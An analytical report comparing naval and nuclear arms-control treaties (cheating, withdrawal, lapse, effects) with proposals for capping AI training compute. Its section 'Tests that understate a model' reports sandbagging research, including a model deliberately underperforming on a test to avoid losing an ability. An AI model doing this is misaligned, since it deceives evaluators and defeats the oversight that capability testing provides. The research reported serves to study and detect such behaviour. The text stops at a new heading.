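Germany declared *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the limit it had accepted in its 1935 agreement with Britain. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) explains that the agreement tied German rearmament to the rules of the Washington and London treaties. The finished ship displaced about 41,000 tons. Germany had also declared a shallow draught, and British planners concluded from this that the ship was meant for the Baltic, though they might have suspected that the figure was false. No body ever ruled on the breach, and Hitler renounced the agreement in 1939, before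 *Bismarck* entered service.

| Ship | Limit for one ship (tons) | Declared | Actual | Over the limit | Over the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | 33,000 | 33,000 | About 36,000 | 9% | 9% |
| *Gorizia* | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% | 17% |
| *Mogami*, as strengthened | 10,000 | 8,500 | 11,200 | 12% | 32% |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 35,000 | About 41,000 | 17% | 17% |

These excesses were only a little larger than a naval attaché could miss, but he would have noticed a ship of twice the legal size. Naval Gazing argues that the treaties were therefore valuable even against cheats. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons had a substantial advantage over a rival that kept to the limit, but it was much easier to fight than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns.

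The extra tonnage seldom decided anything in the war that followed. Two of *Gorizia*'s sister ships, *Zara* and *Fiume*, were better armoured than most treaty cruisers, but British battleships wrecked both within minutes off Cape Matapan in March 1941. *Bismarck* sank *Hood* that May, but the two ships weighed about the same, and the British sank *Bismarck* three days later. Japan's false figures mattered more because they let it build an additional ship.

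The lies about tonnage damaged trust less than one might expect, mainly because the other navies discovered them late or kept quiet about them. Japan's open demand for equality did far more to break up the naval treaty system than the tonnage it concealed.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that was much too large to hide. American satellites photographed it under construction in 1983. The treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because otherwise they might also guide interceptors and help to defend the whole country. The Krasnoyarsk radar was some 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory.

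The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty permitted radars for that purpose anywhere. Its design and the direction it faced were poorly suited to that task, and it closely resembled the Soviet Union's other early-warning radars. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its new radars in Greenland and England, which the Americans described as permitted upgrades of old ones.

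Mikhail Gorbachev's government gave way in stages. In September 1987 it let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished radar, and the next month it announced a pause in construction. The United States made clear that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle it without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation of the ABM Treaty.

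The Krasnoyarsk radar never operated, and it did not affect the treaty's central cap of 100 interceptors. It would have closed a gap in Soviet warning of missiles from submarines in the North Pacific. To close the gap legally, the Soviet Union would have had to build in the far north-east, where permafrost and distance made construction far more expensive. According to later Soviet accounts, it chose Krasnoyarsk for this reason. It therefore seems to have broken the treaty to save money on a warning system it could have built legally.

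The political damage far outweighed the saving. For six years, opponents of arms control could point to one photograph as proof that the Soviet Union cheated, and arguing that the radar had modest military value did not rebut them. The commission did not resolve the case, although the evidence was strong enough in 1984. The case was resolved by 1989 because the Soviet leadership had come to want a new treaty more than it wanted the radar.

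### Tests that understate a model

A developer could break a limit on AI capability by submitting a model that performs below its real ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of an exercise that resembled an inspection. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify those models.

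The second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging, or hiding their ability. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Examining their internal workings looked more promising but was not dependable. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an inspector who treated any improvement as proof of cheating would have accused innocent developers.

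A model can deceive its testers even if its developer does not intend it to. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave several models a multiplication test and told them in accompanying documents that a high score would lead to the removal of their ability to multiply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which normally answered almost every question correctly, then got only about a third right. Apollo had designed the situation to provoke this, so the result shows that a model can hold back without being trained to, but is weak evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary test.

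An international inspector would therefore want permission to train a copy of the model and see how far it improved. The inspector would need the model's weights, or at least supervised access to them, and the weights are what a developer most wants to keep from a rival.

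## How the limits were revised, renounced and allowed to lapse

Rather than break the naval and nuclear limits they no longer wanted, governments mostly used the treaties' own provisions for revising, suspending or ending them, or let the treaties expire. A few sentences in the original treaties determined how quickly a party could leave and whether the others stayed bound.

### The terms for changing or leaving a treaty

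The Washington treaty of 1922 could not end before 31 December 1936. Under Article XXIII, any party could end it on that date by giving notice at least two years earlier. If nobody did, the treaty would continue until two years after someone gave notice. One power could end the treaty for all five without giving a reason, and the five then had to meet in conference within a year. This rule meant that no navy would have to obey limits that a rival had escaped, but it also let the least satisfied government end the treaty for everyone.

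Article XXI called for a conference eight years after the treaty came into force, to consider technical and scientific developments. The review was due in 1931, but the London conference of 1930 in effect replaced it. Any amendment needed the consent of all five parties. Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, if it thought the war affected its naval security.

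The London treaty of 1930 added an escalator clause, Article 21, which allowed the United States, Britain or Japan to raise its total for a type of smaller warship if building by an outsider threatened its security. The other two could then raise theirs in proportion. In July 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers otherwise due for scrapping. Because the American destroyer total equalled Britain's and Japan's was about 70 per cent of it, the United States could also keep 40,000 tons and Japan about 28,000. An escalator clause therefore preserves the ratio among the parties, but an outsider's build-up can raise all their limits.

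Under the nuclear treaties, either side could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to say what the events were, but nobody else could rule that they were not serious enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit terms of eight agreements and notes that New START halved START I's notice period.

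| Agreement | Agreed duration | Reason for leaving early | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | No early exit; no reason needed from 1936 | Two years |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years | Supreme interests | Six months |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Supreme interests | Six months |
| START I | 15 years, then five at a time | Supreme interests | Six months |
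| New START | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Supreme interests | Three months |

The length of notice matters only relative to the time a party needs to build up. A battleship took three to four years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies time to order their own before the first new rival ship was afloat. Three months is shorter than the time a nuclear power would need to put many more warheads on its submarines, but much longer than it would need to load its bombers.

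### Japan's notice and the treaty of 1936

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its navy had resented the ratio since 1922. In talks in London that autumn, Japan had asked for a common upper limit on the total tonnage of each fleet. The Americans and the British refused because their fleets had to cover more than one ocean, and with equal totals Japan would have been far stronger than either in the western Pacific. Japan repeated the demand when the full conference opened in December 1935, and walked out on 15 January 1936 after the other powers rejected it.

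The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March, which limited individual ships but set no fleet totals or ratios. New battleships could still weigh up to 35,000 tons, but their guns could be no larger than 14 inches. The limit for new carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000. The parties also stopped building cruisers with 8-inch guns. The gun limit for battleships would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted 14 by April 1937, and a party could exceed the other limits if a country outside the treaty did so first.

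After Japan refused the 14-inch limit, the United States gave its two new battleships, *North Carolina* and *Washington*, 16-inch guns, although their armour was designed to resist 14-inch shells. Britain had laid down *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could, and kept their 14-inch guns to avoid a delay. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building ships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan would not say. Three months earlier it had laid down *Yamato*, which was nearly twice that size. In June the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

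### Who gained when the naval cap ended

The R Street Institute cites Japan's exit as a warning about AI. It argues that Japan began unrestricted building while the other powers' navies were organised around limits Japan no longer recognised, so the treaty had favoured the party willing to leave. The first way to test this argument is to look at what each country built.

| Battleships and battlecruisers | Japan | United States | Britain |
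|---|---|---|---|
| In service at the end of 1936 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Laid down from 1937 to 1941 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Of these, completed by the end of 1941 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Leaving the treaty did not improve Japan's position in battleships. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it had 10, including one it had disarmed under the treaty and since rearmed, and the United States had 17. That is 59 per cent, almost exactly the ratio Japan had left the treaty to escape. *Yamato*, the most powerful battleship in the world, entered service nine days later. It had cost Japan a great deal, and it sank few enemy ships, if any, before American aircraft destroyed it in 1945.

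Japan gained more in aircraft carriers. The treaty had allowed it 81,000 tons. In 1941 it completed *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*, of about 25,700 tons each, which together would have taken up nearly two-thirds of that allowance. By December it had ten carriers, four of them small. The United States had seven, all large or medium, but had to divide them between two oceans. Six Japanese carriers, including both new ones, attacked Pearl Harbor. For a few months Japan's navy was stronger in the Pacific than the ratio would have allowed.

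Japanese planners knew the gain would not last. Across all types of warship, Japan had about 70 per cent of American tonnage in late 1941, the ratio it had asked for twenty years earlier. But the American economy was roughly five times as large, and in July 1940 Congress had authorised another 1.3 million tons of warships, more than the whole Japanese navy then had. The planners expected the ratio to fall to about 65 per cent in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944. This was one of their reasons for going to war in 1941, while they still had a chance of winning.

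R Street is therefore right that a party can gain by leaving first, particularly if it has prepared designs in secret, as Japan had been doing for *Yamato* since late 1934. The British and American battleships of 1937 also show that the other parties lost something by keeping to limits on individual ships after Japan had left. But Japan's notice released every party on the same day, so its partners were not bound while it built freely. They chose to accept the 1936 limits, which included an escape clause that they later used. In the longer run, the country with the largest industry gained most from the end of the cap. On current estimates of AI computing capacity, the United States, which R Street is trying to protect, would be in that position.

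A second worry is that a cap postpones building and so causes a surge later. The three largest navies laid down only two battleships from the signing of the 1922 treaty to the end of 1936, then 22 in the next five years. Some of this was postponed building. By the end of 1936, seven of the fifteen American battleships were at least 20 years old, the age at which the 1922 treaty allowed replacement, but the London treaty had cancelled the replacements.

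Most of the surge had other causes. Japan invaded China in July 1937, and Germany was rearming. Congress approved a 20 per cent larger navy in 1938, then a huge expansion in July 1940, a month after France surrendered. The US navy laid down three of its ten new battleships between July 1940 and January 1941. Had there been no treaty, governments would probably have built ships for the same reasons, in addition to those they would have built in the 1920s.

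The cap also made rapid rearmament harder. With so few battleships to build, British firms closed slipways and gave up much of their capacity to make armour and heavy guns. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it was so short of armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia. A cap on AI that stopped companies from training large models but let them keep buying chips would have the opposite effect. Their data centres would grow every year, and as soon as the cap ended the companies could use them all for training.

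### SALT II, observed without a treaty

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never voted on it. Each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president, but he kept to this policy for more than five years. In 1985 he had the navy disable an older submarine's missile tubes to make room under the limits for a new submarine.

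In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT II limits would no longer govern American decisions, and cited Soviet violations such as the Krasnoyarsk radar. On 28 November the air force put into service its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. This took the United States over the combined limit of 1,320 for such bombers and missiles with MIRVs. The treaty would have expired in December 1985 anyway.

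The Soviet Union condemned the step but said it would stay within the limits for the time being. It had 2,348 missile launchers around 1980 and still had 2,338 in 1990. The two sides banned intermediate-range missiles in the meantime and signed START I in 1991. Neither had planned to build many more launchers, and both had become more interested in accuracy and in replacing old missiles. Ending a cap may change very little if the cap is close to what the parties want to own.

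### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 had no end date. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and in June 2002 the United States became free to build any missile defence it liked. In a public statement that Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile smaller states. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

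The case that an extraordinary event had occurred was weak. The Soviet Union had broken up ten years earlier, and no state that worried Bush yet had a missile that could reach the American mainland. But under the clause, the judgement was his to make. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake that did not threaten Russia's security. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force. The two presidents had already signed a short treaty to reduce deployed warheads, so the end of one cap did not immediately end the others.

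After leaving the treaty, the United States built only a limited missile defence. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 that the treaty had allowed. It had needed to leave because the treaty prohibited any defence of the whole country, restricted where interceptors could go, and banned many of the tests that the Pentagon planned. Russia objected less to the number of interceptors than to losing the treaty's limits on what the United States could build later.

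### How New START ran out

New START nearly ended in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Trump proposed a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted new checks and a freeze on all warheads. Russia refused. Two weeks after taking office, with two days of the original term left, President Biden agreed with Putin to the full five-year extension, which the treaty allowed only once.

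Verification under the treaty then ended before its limits did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty had no provision for this, and the American government called the suspension legally invalid. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States stopped sending its own. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's conditions for returning were an end to American support for Ukraine and talks that included the British and French arsenals.

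Russia said it would still respect the caps, and largely seems to have done so. The State Department reported that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. An excess of 20 or 30 warheads would have no military importance, but inspectors could probably have determined whether there was one, which satellites could not do.

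On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February that it had received no formal answer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired the next day. Trump posted that he wanted a new and better treaty, and his officials said it should include China and cover Russia's short-range weapons. China had already refused to take part.

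### The six-month understanding

On the day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months while they worked on a successor. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described this as a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed the next day that the two sides had discussed the need to start negotiations soon. But he said that any extension could only be formal and that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere" (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*).

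Some accounts later treated the understanding as fact. In August, a background note in *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, said that the two countries had agreed in February to observe the treaty for at least six months. The note is weak evidence because the same article says that Washington was not interested in keeping the limits. Neither government has confirmed a deal. Most likely the negotiators discussed one and their presidents never approved it.

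Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In July Vedomosti's *Рябков: США выбрали гонку вооружений* (2026) reported the view of Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, that Washington had chosen an arms race. Six months after Lavrov spoke, the promise was still in place, but Kommersant's source in the foreign ministry said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in new proposals. In October Peskov called the lack of any treaty extremely dangerous, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

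### How fast the arsenals could grow

By December 2026 there was little public sign that either country had exceeded the old limits. Topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026) summarises an estimate by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists that the United States had about 1,370 warheads on missiles and another 300 at bomber bases in February 2026. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which would have made the total roughly 1,430. The United States also had about 1,930 warheads in storage and planned to retire several hundred of them by 2030.

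The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many of the stored warheads each side could load.

| Force | United States | Russia | Time needed by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more | Considerable; several years for some silos |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more | 200 to 300 more | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |

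The American figure for land-based missiles comes from about 200 missiles that now carry one warhead and could carry three. The submarine figure is a practical estimate, below the 800 or 900 warheads that could be added if every missile carried the maximum of eight, because a crew with only full missiles could not fire a small number of warheads. Together, the two additions would raise the number of warheads on American missiles from 1,370 to about 2,200, or by roughly 60 per cent. With bombers included, each side could nearly double its deployed force, though the Federation thinks a complete reload highly unlikely.

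Neither country would have to build a new warhead to do this. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told senators in February that Russia could get ahead in a race to reload if the United States started one. The American government has kept the option open, and Thomas DiNanno, its senior arms control official, said the president could order the use of this reserve. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) argued the same month that a build-up was possible but not inevitable.

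The submarine force is one example of how slowly this has moved. Since March 2026 the navy has been free to spend money on reopening the 56 missile tubes it disabled to meet the treaty's limits. In October, in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, Howard (2026), a naval officer, still counted 20 working tubes on each of the 14 submarines. Howard complains that the 12 replacement submarines will have only 192 tubes, which is 43 per cent fewer than the original 336 but 31 per cent fewer than the 280 in use. Unless the plans change, the United States will have fewer launchers at sea than it had under the treaty.

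American planners may put more effort into other weapons. Soha cites an NBC report from August that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with a larger role for short-range nuclear weapons, which New START never limited. Without inspections and data exchanges, outsiders will also be slower to notice if either side deploys more warheads.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date for it. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985 and that the five oldest nuclear powers reaffirmed in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement contains no steps towards limits on arsenals.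 According to The Korea Times, Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, objects that the 2022 statement went further, because it included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five powers have also held formal discussions of nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. The five could agree to such a freeze quickly if they wanted to, but it would be difficult to verify without inspections.

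That day, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called a hard thing to do. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads for its armed forces, still nearly three times the Chinese total. No Chinese statement confirms Trump's account, but if it is accurate, China has at least named a condition. By December the three governments had not begun to negotiate over that condition.

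### Finke's proposal for ending an AI cap

In a July 2026 paper, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks how an AI cap should end. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft. Finke surveys eight agreements, including some on biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines what success would end its restrictions. They mostly deal with a party that wants to leave before then.

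Deciding when to relax a limit matters less for warships, since nobody in 1922 thought battleships would one day be safe enough to build without limit. But most people who want to cap AI training expect to raise the cap once they know how to build stronger systems safely. Finke calls the test for raising it a relaxation condition and grades several candidates on accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen) and sovereignty (how much freedom it leaves each state).

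| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Ending a cap once AI is safe enough would best fit its purpose, but that condition is the hardest to write. Finke considers a council of experts that would rule on whether AI had become safe enough, but a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how cautious to be. Companies that want to train larger models would try to satisfy the wording of any condition, regardless of its intention, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause incidents. A fixed date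 avoids these arguments, but it is not tied to safety and gives developers a day to prepare for.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, and its members would start by creating an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape human control. If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to do research and set binding limits later. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke's limit would apply from the first day.

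Finke would also let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider's was ready. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty and the controversies over withdrawals from the ABM and nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

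The naval precedent does not really support this last step. The Washington treaty had no early exit, but after 14 years any party could end it without giving a reason, and Japan did so at the first opportunity. The precedent better supports a long period in which nobody may leave. The four months' notice is also designed for responding to an outsider, when members want to move quickly, and it gives them much less protection from each other.

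Suppose a member has 100,000 H100 chips doing ordinary work under the agreement. Running at half their peak speed, the chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit in under six hours, and in four months they could complete a training run five hundred times the limit. If the member waits for its four-month notice period to expire before starting, the others have about eight months before it has a new model. If it secretly starts on the day it gives notice, it finishes as the agreement ends. Inspectors would have to keep full access throughout the notice period, when the departing government has the least reason to cooperate.

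### What a permanent cap would need

An agreement that limited each country's share of AI power would have to last much longer than five years. Unlimited duration is easy to write into a treaty and may help a little. The ABM Treaty had it and was in force for almost 30 years, twice as long as START I or New START, but the clause did not stop a president who wanted to leave. Omitting the exit clause would not guarantee that countries stay either. Finke cites the 1969 convention on treaties, under which a party may still try to leave if the circumstances that led it to agree have changed fundamentally and unforeseeably. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty. Other governments dispute whether this was legal, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

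What happens if nobody acts may matter more. New START ended because keeping limits in place required a new agreement and the two governments did not reach one, so Trump never had to announce a withdrawal or explain why American security required it. The Washington treaty's limits would have continued if Japan had not given notice. Finke's five-year agreement is closer to New START, because a party can end it by refusing every proposed condition and every extension. A permanent cap would be safer if the old numbers stayed in force until the parties agreed on new ones. A government could still leave, as Bush did, but it would have to do so openly and take the blame.

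That rule works only if the old numbers still make sense. The naval powers planned to review their treaty for technical change after eight years. Even if AI training became only three times as efficient each year, after eight years a fixed amount of compute would do what takes 6,561 times as much today. Negotiators cannot wait that long, but if every revision needs everyone's consent, a dissatisfied party can use each one to demand better terms. They could negotiate less often by scheduling changes in the original agreement, such as a compute limit that falls every year unless the parties vote to stop it. A cap on shares is easier to keep up to date, since a formula such as "no more than twice the capacity of the next largest member" adjusts automatically as everyone's computers improve.

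The parties would also have to decide whether the cap ends for everyone when one member leaves. If it does, a country that leaves frees its rivals to build too. That should deter a country that expects to lose an unrestricted race, although it did not deter Japan. If the others stay bound, the cap survives a minor member's departure, but they may be exposed if a major one leaves. The escalator clause of 1930 suggests a compromise in which the remaining members keep their limits but may raise them in proportion to what the departing country builds. They would need to know what it was building, and a country outside the treaty can easily refuse to tell them, as Japan did in February 1938.

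## What the limits achieved while they lasted

The naval and nuclear caps have all ended, but most of them held for years, and fleets and arsenals often shrank in that time. The caps may not have caused the reductions, because a government that already plans to shrink its navy can sign a treaty that requires it to. To judge a cap's effect, we would need to compare what each party built with what it would have built without the cap, which nobody can observe.

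Historians have to estimate what a treaty's limits achieved. They read the building plans from before the treaty and check whether legislatures were funding them. They also compare what each country built with what the treaty allowed, because a cap directly restrains only a country that has reached it. Suppose a treaty allows countries A and B ten ships each, and after a decade A has six and B has ten. The cap may well explain why B stopped at ten, but it can explain why A stopped at six only indirectly, if A would have built more to keep up with an unrestricted B.

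### Ships scrapped and ships never started

The three largest navies gave up almost 1.8 million tons of capital ships under the final terms of the Washington treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk. The table compares this with the tonnage on the treaty's lists of ships to keep.

| Country | Given up (tons) | Kept (tons) | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 771,000 | 500,650 | About 60% |
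| Britain | 591,000 | 580,450 | About 50% |
| Japan | 415,000 | 301,320 | About 60% |

Unfinished ships count here at their planned weight, so much of this tonnage never went to sea. Maurer and Maurer put the total at 66 ships scrapped or cancelled, and Hoffman adds that most were outdated or still under construction. The American battleship *Washington* was about three-quarters complete when work stopped in February 1922, and the navy sank it as a target in 1924.

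New construction fell even more sharply. The United States laid down 15 capital ships from 1919 to 1921, and Japan laid down six. Under the treaty, the three largest navies began only two, both British, in December 1922. France and Italy, which the treaty allowed to replace old ships sooner, together began six between 1932 and 1936.

Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) describes the American admirals' plan for the conference, in which the United States would finish its delayed building programme and match Britain at 820,000 tons of capital ships. The treaty's limit of 525,000 tons was 36 per cent lower. The treaty had much less effect on the balance between the navies. Hoffman estimates that without it Japan would have had 55 per cent of American strength in capital ships, compared with 60 per cent under the treaty.

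### Whether governments would have cut anyway

Hoffman notes that American naval spending fell to one-sixth of its 1918 level after the treaty, but most of that fall had happened before the conference met. Government accounts show that the navy spent about $2 billion in the year to June 1919, $650 million in the year to June 1921 and $333 million two years later. About four-fifths of the reduction therefore came with the end of the war, and the treaty can explain at most the halving after 1921. Spending then stayed between roughly $300 million and $375 million a year until 1934.

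The other two navies also spent less. British naval spending fell from about £80 million in 1921–22 to £58 million in 1923–24 and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. Japan's naval budget roughly halved between 1921 and the mid-1920s.

All three governments had reasons to save money with or without a treaty. Britain's national debt had grown from about £0.7 billion before the war to nearly £8 billion in 1920. Fanning notes that the navy was the largest item in both the American and Japanese budgets. Hoffman points out that in 1919 Congress rejected President Wilson's new building programme and cut the money for sailors below what the existing fleet needed. That August, the British cabinet decided to stop work on ships under construction.

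Hoffman's argument that domestic politics mattered more than the treaties is strongest for the years after 1922, when the United States built less than the treaties allowed. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised one aircraft carrier, 22 other surface warships and six submarines. It removed all money for new construction in 1932 and 1933, and President Herbert Hoover did not ask for any new ships. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, while Japan had reached its own. American plans that year aimed to reach full treaty strength only in 1942, according to Arms Control Wonk. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation at London in 1930, later blamed Congress and the president, not the treaty, for the shortfall.

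The argument is weaker for 1921. Congress had slowed the battleship programme but not cancelled it, and Hughes offered to scrap the 15 unfinished American ships. Britain had also resumed building. In October 1921, during a severe slump, it ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, and suspended the orders only after hearing Hughes's offer. Japan laid down two more battlecruisers while the conference was in session. All three governments disliked the race, but they were still funding it when the treaty stopped it.

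Any estimate of how long they would have gone on paying is guesswork. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, a race would have consumed enormous sums by the mid-1920s, and Japan would have run out of money first and had to either stop being a first-class naval power or go to war. This leaves out the possibility that Japan would have built more slowly. Costlow quotes Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, as wanting to scrap his plan for a larger fleet "when given a chance". Without a treaty, he would have had to tell his officers that Japan was cutting its programme and getting nothing in return.

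The treaties probably restrained Japan more than anyone else. Japan used its full carrier allowance, and Hoffman reports that in 1930 and 1931, when a liberal government was enforcing the London limits, its building programmes fell to their lowest level since the First World War. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar agreements, similarly concluded that Japan might have gained much more ground without the limits, given American reluctance to build. A country can therefore benefit from a cap on its rivals even if it does not intend to use its own full allowance.

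### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 in 2025, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Almost all of this 83 per cent fall took place in the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The total is still falling because both countries are dismantling retired warheads, but the number available to the world's armed forces has begun to rise again.

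No treaty between Washington and Moscow ever required either country to dismantle a warhead, so each could store the warheads it took off its missiles. Russia has never published its warhead total, but the United States has published its own for each year up to 2023, so we can see when the American reductions happened.

| Period | American warheads at start | At end | Change | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
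| 1967–1990 | 31,255 | 21,392 | −9,863 | Retirement of older weapons |
| 1990–1994 | 21,392 | 10,979 | −10,413 | End of the Cold War; unilateral cuts |
| 1994–2003 | 10,979 | 10,027 | −952 | START I in force |
| 2003–2007 | 10,027 | 5,709 | −4,318 | Unilateral cuts |
| 2007–2023 | 5,709 | 3,748 | −1,961 | Further retirements; New START in force from 2011 |

The American stockpile had already fallen by almost a third by 1990, mostly during the Cold War. The United States removed 17,644 warheads after 1990, five-sixths of them in two short periods when no treaty required it. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would destroy America's ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The second large reduction followed a 2004 decision by President George W. Bush.

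START I, by contrast, reduced the number of deployed weapons but hardly changed the size of the stockpile. Under the treaty's counting rules, American deployed warheads fell from 10,563 in 1990 to 5,949 in 2001. The United States stored many of the warheads it removed from deployment in case relations with Russia got worse.

The treaties reduced the number of missiles that could carry stored warheads. By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty alone. START I also gave the United States and Russia a legal framework for removing more than 3,000 long-range warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus after the Soviet Union broke up. The last of these reached Russia in 1996. Without that framework, the world might have had three more nuclear powers, a danger that total warhead counts don't measure.

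The unilateral cuts and the treaties also depended on each other. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START I two months before their announcements of 1991, so neither had to fear a build-up of long-range weapons if he gave up short-range ones. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, writes that many arms controllers look back on the years from 1988 to 1998 as a golden era, in which the two sides concluded treaties and made unilateral cuts in parallel. Unilateral cuts are fast because nobody has to negotiate definitions or inspections, but this also makes them hard to check. American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its promises.

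The end of the Cold War best explains most of the decline, since it made both kinds of reduction possible. Costlow notes that the Reagan administration's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, when it signed the INF Treaty. The important change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. Treaties determined which weapons were cut, made some of the cuts easier to verify and made them last longer, but they were probably not the main reason the two governments wanted fewer weapons.

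### Knowing what the other side has

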